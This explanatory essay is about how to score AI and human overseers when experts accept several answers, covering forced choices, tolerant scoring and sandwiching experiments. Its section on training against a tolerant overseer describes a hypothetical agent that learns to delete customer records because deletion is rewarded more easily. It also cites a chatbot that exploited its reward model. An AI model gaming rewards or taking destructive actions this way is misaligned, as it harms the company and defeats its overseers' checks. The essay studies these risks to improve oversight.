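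If three of the 30 experts who accept only "yes" press the wrong button and record "no", E changes the counts from 40 "no" only, 30 "yes" only and 30 both to 43, 27 and 30. If everyone who accepts both answers chooses "no", F turns this into 73 votes for "no" and 27 for "yes", which hides the fact that 30 of the experts who voted "no" also accept "yes". Asking everyone again might correct the three slips, but it would not fix this, because an expert who accepts both answers may choose "no" every time.

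An early version of the paper used simulations to compare how human rating errors and forced choices affect the selection of an overseer. Even when 30 percent of the human ratings were wrong, the errors distorted the selection less than forced choices did. Human errors affect the scores of all the candidate overseers, so they change the ranking less. Forced choices can change it a great deal because candidates differ in which answer they tend to pick when more than one is reasonable. A model that usually chooses "yes" in such cases will score poorly against experts who usually choose "no", even if its response sets are the same as theirs. But the simulated overseers made no errors themselves, so the comparison may understate how much error matters in practice.

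The separation is also hard to make in practice. The response sets that researchers collect from experts already reflect any slips. From one round of answers, researchers can't tell that three of the 43 experts who recorded only "no" did so by mistake.

### Choosing the wrong overseer

An overseer's response set, the set of answers they accept, can be scored by comparing it with the share of experts who accept each answer. In the headache example, 60 percent of experts accept "yes" and 70 percent accept "no". An overseer who accepts both has a mean squared error of (0.4² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.125, and one who accepts only "no" has an error of (0.6² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.225, so the first is closer to the experts. But if both must give one answer and the first says "yes", a key with only the majority's "no" will rank the second higher.

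In the published version of their study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that overseers selected using forced choices performed as much as 31 percent worse than those selected using response sets. An August 2025 preprint, which covered eight models and found a gap of at most 30 percent, gives an example from a task about toxic comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they were scored against forced choices. Against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30 percent less consistent than Mistral Small with human decisions about which outputs were toxic.

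These are the largest losses, not typical ones. Guerdan and colleagues also did not have people's full response sets for these tasks, so they partly assumed them, using a parameter, β, to represent the answers that forced choices had left out. The results therefore show how badly a developer could choose if people accept more answers than they record, but they don't measure how often this happens. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, raters often accepted more than one reply, which suggests that it is common for at least some questions.

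For developers who have only forced choices, the early version of the paper recommended comparing distributions of votes instead of majority labels. In the August preprint, Guerdan and colleagues report that a distributional measure can be unreliable too, because it still relies on forced choices. In the simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task led to overseers as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on an underspecified one, which is a reason to fix the question before hiring more raters.

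### An overseer who accepts everything

Tolerant scoring can be too easy to satisfy. Coverage, for example, measures only whether an overseer's response set includes the answers that experts accept, so an overseer who accepts every answer gets a perfect score. Squared error corrects this. Suppose all the experts accept "no" and only 5 percent also accept "yes". An overseer who accepts both has an error of 0.45, compared with about 0.001 for one who accepts only "no".

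Indiscriminate approval is harder to detect when overseers give one verdict each. Suppose that 650 of the 700 unanimous health replies are fine and 50 are dangerous, and that "fine" is one of the acceptable verdicts on all 300 divided replies. An overseer who answers "fine" without reading anything scores 95 percent and misses every dangerous reply.

Calderon and colleagues found this weakness in their own test. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, the majority gave 89 percent of them the top score of 5 for consistency, so an overseer who always answered "5" would have passed. To correct for this, they give more weight to items whose majority answer is rarer. If the 50 dangerous replies together count as much as the 650 harmless ones, the overseer who always says "fine" scores 50 percent on the unanimous replies, the same as random guessing. Researchers could also report how many dangerous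 replies each overseer caught.

### Mistakes in the list of acceptable answers

An answer that some experts accept might be a legitimate view or a mistake. Requiring a minimum level of support can exclude mistakes, but it also excludes uncommon views. Suppose ten experts each have an independent 10 percent chance of accepting a particular bad answer. The table compares that answer with a legitimate view that 20 percent of all experts hold.

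| Experts needed to put an answer on the list | Chance that the bad answer gets on | Chance that the legitimate view gets on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | 62% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 32% |

A threshold of three experts excludes most mistakes, but it also excludes the legitimate view about two-thirds of the time. With more experts, the share accepting a mistake would settle near 10 percent and the share accepting the legitimate view near 20 percent. That would separate the two better, but only if researchers already knew to set the threshold between those shares. An answer that half the experts accept because they share a false belief would pass any of these thresholds.

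Researchers have to examine the answers as well as count them. To test whether a disagreement is legitimate, they correct any factual errors, ask the question again and ask for reasons. The VariErr project showed that these tests remove some answers. The answers that remain are better described as validated than as correct, since experts can defend a mistake consistently.

### Training against a tolerant overseer

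Scoring an overseer affects only the experiment, but using its verdicts as rewards also changes the system it oversees. Accepting several judgments then creates a further problem. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to "clean up the customer database". One person might take this to mean merging duplicate records, and another might think it also includes deleting customers who haven't bought anything for a year. If the overseer accepts either reading, training will favour whichever one earns rewards more easily.

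Suppose deleting records earns a reward on 95 percent of attempts and merging them earns one on 80 percent, and the agent can't predict which attempts will be rewarded. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of deleting rather than merging by e^(0.15/0.05), or about 20. Each approval might be defensible, but the company would end up with an agent that nearly always deletes customer records.

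The evidence for this risk is indirect. The studies by Guerdan and colleagues and by Calderon and colleagues scored overseers but did not train other systems on their verdicts. In the 2026 experiment by Fang and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit its reward model, but that model gave single scores and had no list of acceptable readings. Im's lenient overseer, GPT-4.1 mini, would have rewarded an agent for all 11 forbidden changes, but its leniency came from mistakes, whereas a tolerant overseer might approve only what some expert would approve.

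A strict answer key doesn't remove the problem either. Training rewards whatever the key accepts, and SWE-bench Verified's tests accepted some working solutions and rejected others.

A developer who accepts several verdicts when scoring overseers can still be strict when rewarding a system. Guerdan and colleagues leave how strict to be with rewards to whoever uses the verdicts. A platform that removes toxic comments might remove any comment that is toxic on one reasonable reading. In the headache example, 60 percent of experts accept the verdict "risky". A developer could withhold the reward from any reply that more than 20 percent consider risky on some reasonable reading, while still giving an overseer full credit for answering "no". Applying this rule to everything would make the assistant extremely cautious, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting customer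 records. In that case, the agent could also earn its reward by asking which reading the company meant.

### One expert in five

Suppose five security experts review a change to a program. Four consider it safe. The fifth notices that anyone who edits a number in the web address can read another customer's invoices. If the fifth expert is right, every method that relies on counting gives the wrong result:

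- The majority label is "safe".
- Closeness to the experts' shares rewards an overseer for reporting an 80 percent chance that the change is safe.
- If one expert is enough to make an answer acceptable, "safe" and "unsafe" both earn credit. If two are necessary, only "safe" does.
- In the alternative annotator test, an overseer who finds the flaw loses this item to four of the five experts and ties with the fifth.

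Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to a lone annotator who flags a problem, or to annotators with higher quality scores. This would help if researchers already knew whose warnings to trust, but it would also give extra weight to a nervous expert who flags every change. It is better to try the attack by editing the address and seeing whose invoice appears. If the attack works, "unsafe" is the only right answer and the four experts made a mistake; otherwise, the fifth expert did.

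Disagreement can be evidence that a question has several acceptable answers, but it can also mean that one person looked more carefully. Researchers should therefore investigate a lone objection to a factual claim before deciding how to count it.

Even a rule of investigating every objection would miss some flaws. If each of five experts has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, a majority will find it about 6 percent of the time and at least one will find it 67 percent of the time, so everyone misses it about a third of the time. Researchers who want to know what overseers miss can plant flaws themselves, since they then know the right answer whatever the panel thinks.

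### Two scores in one experiment

The security flaw needs a single key, but a judgment about whether a health assistant is too cautious may need several acceptable answers. An experiment can include both kinds of question if it scores them separately. It could work as follows:

1. Before any overseer begins, the researchers divide each item into checkable claims and contested judgments. In the headache example, whether certain symptoms call for urgent treatment is a checkable medical claim. How much inconvenience a user should accept to avoid a very small risk is contested.
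2. They settle the checkable claims with evidence, such as running the code, consulting records or planting known faults. They investigate every expert's objection, including those that only one expert raises. The key contains one answer for each claim.
3. They give the experts the established facts and ask for every answer they accept on the contested judgments, with reasons. Some weeks later, they ask again. They remove the answers that nobody still defends and publish any other limits they apply.
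4. They ask each overseer for the verdict they would act on and for any other verdicts they would accept.
5. They report the results for claims and judgments separately.

Suppose a sandwiching experiment has 200 checkable claims, 40 of them with planted faults, and 100 contested judgments. Each judgment has three possible answers: too cautious, about right and not cautious enough. Two answers are acceptable on 60 of the judgments and only one is acceptable on the other 40, which leaves 140 unacceptable answers in all. The results might look like this.

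| Overseer | Faults found (of 40) | Sound claims wrongly rejected (of 160) | Acceptable verdicts (of 100) | Unacceptable answers accepted (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 85 | 140 |
| Person alone | 24 | 12 | 94 | 10 |
| Person with an assistant | 34 | 12 | 94 | 10 |

Pooling the claims and the verdicts into one accuracy score would give 82 percent for the overseer who approves everything, 89 percent for the person alone and 92 percent for the person with an assistant. The separate figures are much more informative. They show that approving everything finds no faults, and that the assistant raises the share of faults found from 60 to 85 percent while raising the pooled score by only about three points.

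The table doesn't penalise an overseer for rejecting one of two acceptable answers, since applying a strict but legitimate standard isn't a mistake. Researchers should still record the rejection if the verdicts will be used for training, because a system trained on them will learn to avoid replies that other experts would have accepted.

Separate scores also help distinguish correction from persuasion. If an assistant talks an overseer out of one acceptable verdict and into another, the number of acceptable verdicts stays the same. The researchers could compare the verdicts to see how many had changed.

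Human experts provide a realistic comparison for the contested part. As in the alternative annotator test, researchers can leave out one expert, build the list of acceptable answers from the others' judgments, and score the omitted expert like any other overseer. If experts typically give 95 acceptable verdicts out of 100, an overseer with 94 has little room to improve. For the checkable claims, the ceiling is still 100 percent, because experts who miss a planted fault are wrong no matter how many of them miss it.

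Dividing the items into checkable and contested ones is the hardest part, and it gives the researchers a good deal of power over the scores. If they call a contested judgment checkable, they penalise a legitimate view, and if they call a factual claim contested, they may give credit for a dangerous mistake. Two people could sort the items independently, without seeing any overseer's answers. Where they disagree, the researchers could look for evidence that would settle the claim, and score the items that remain in doubt both ways. If the best overseer changes depending on how those items are classified, the researchers should report both rankings.
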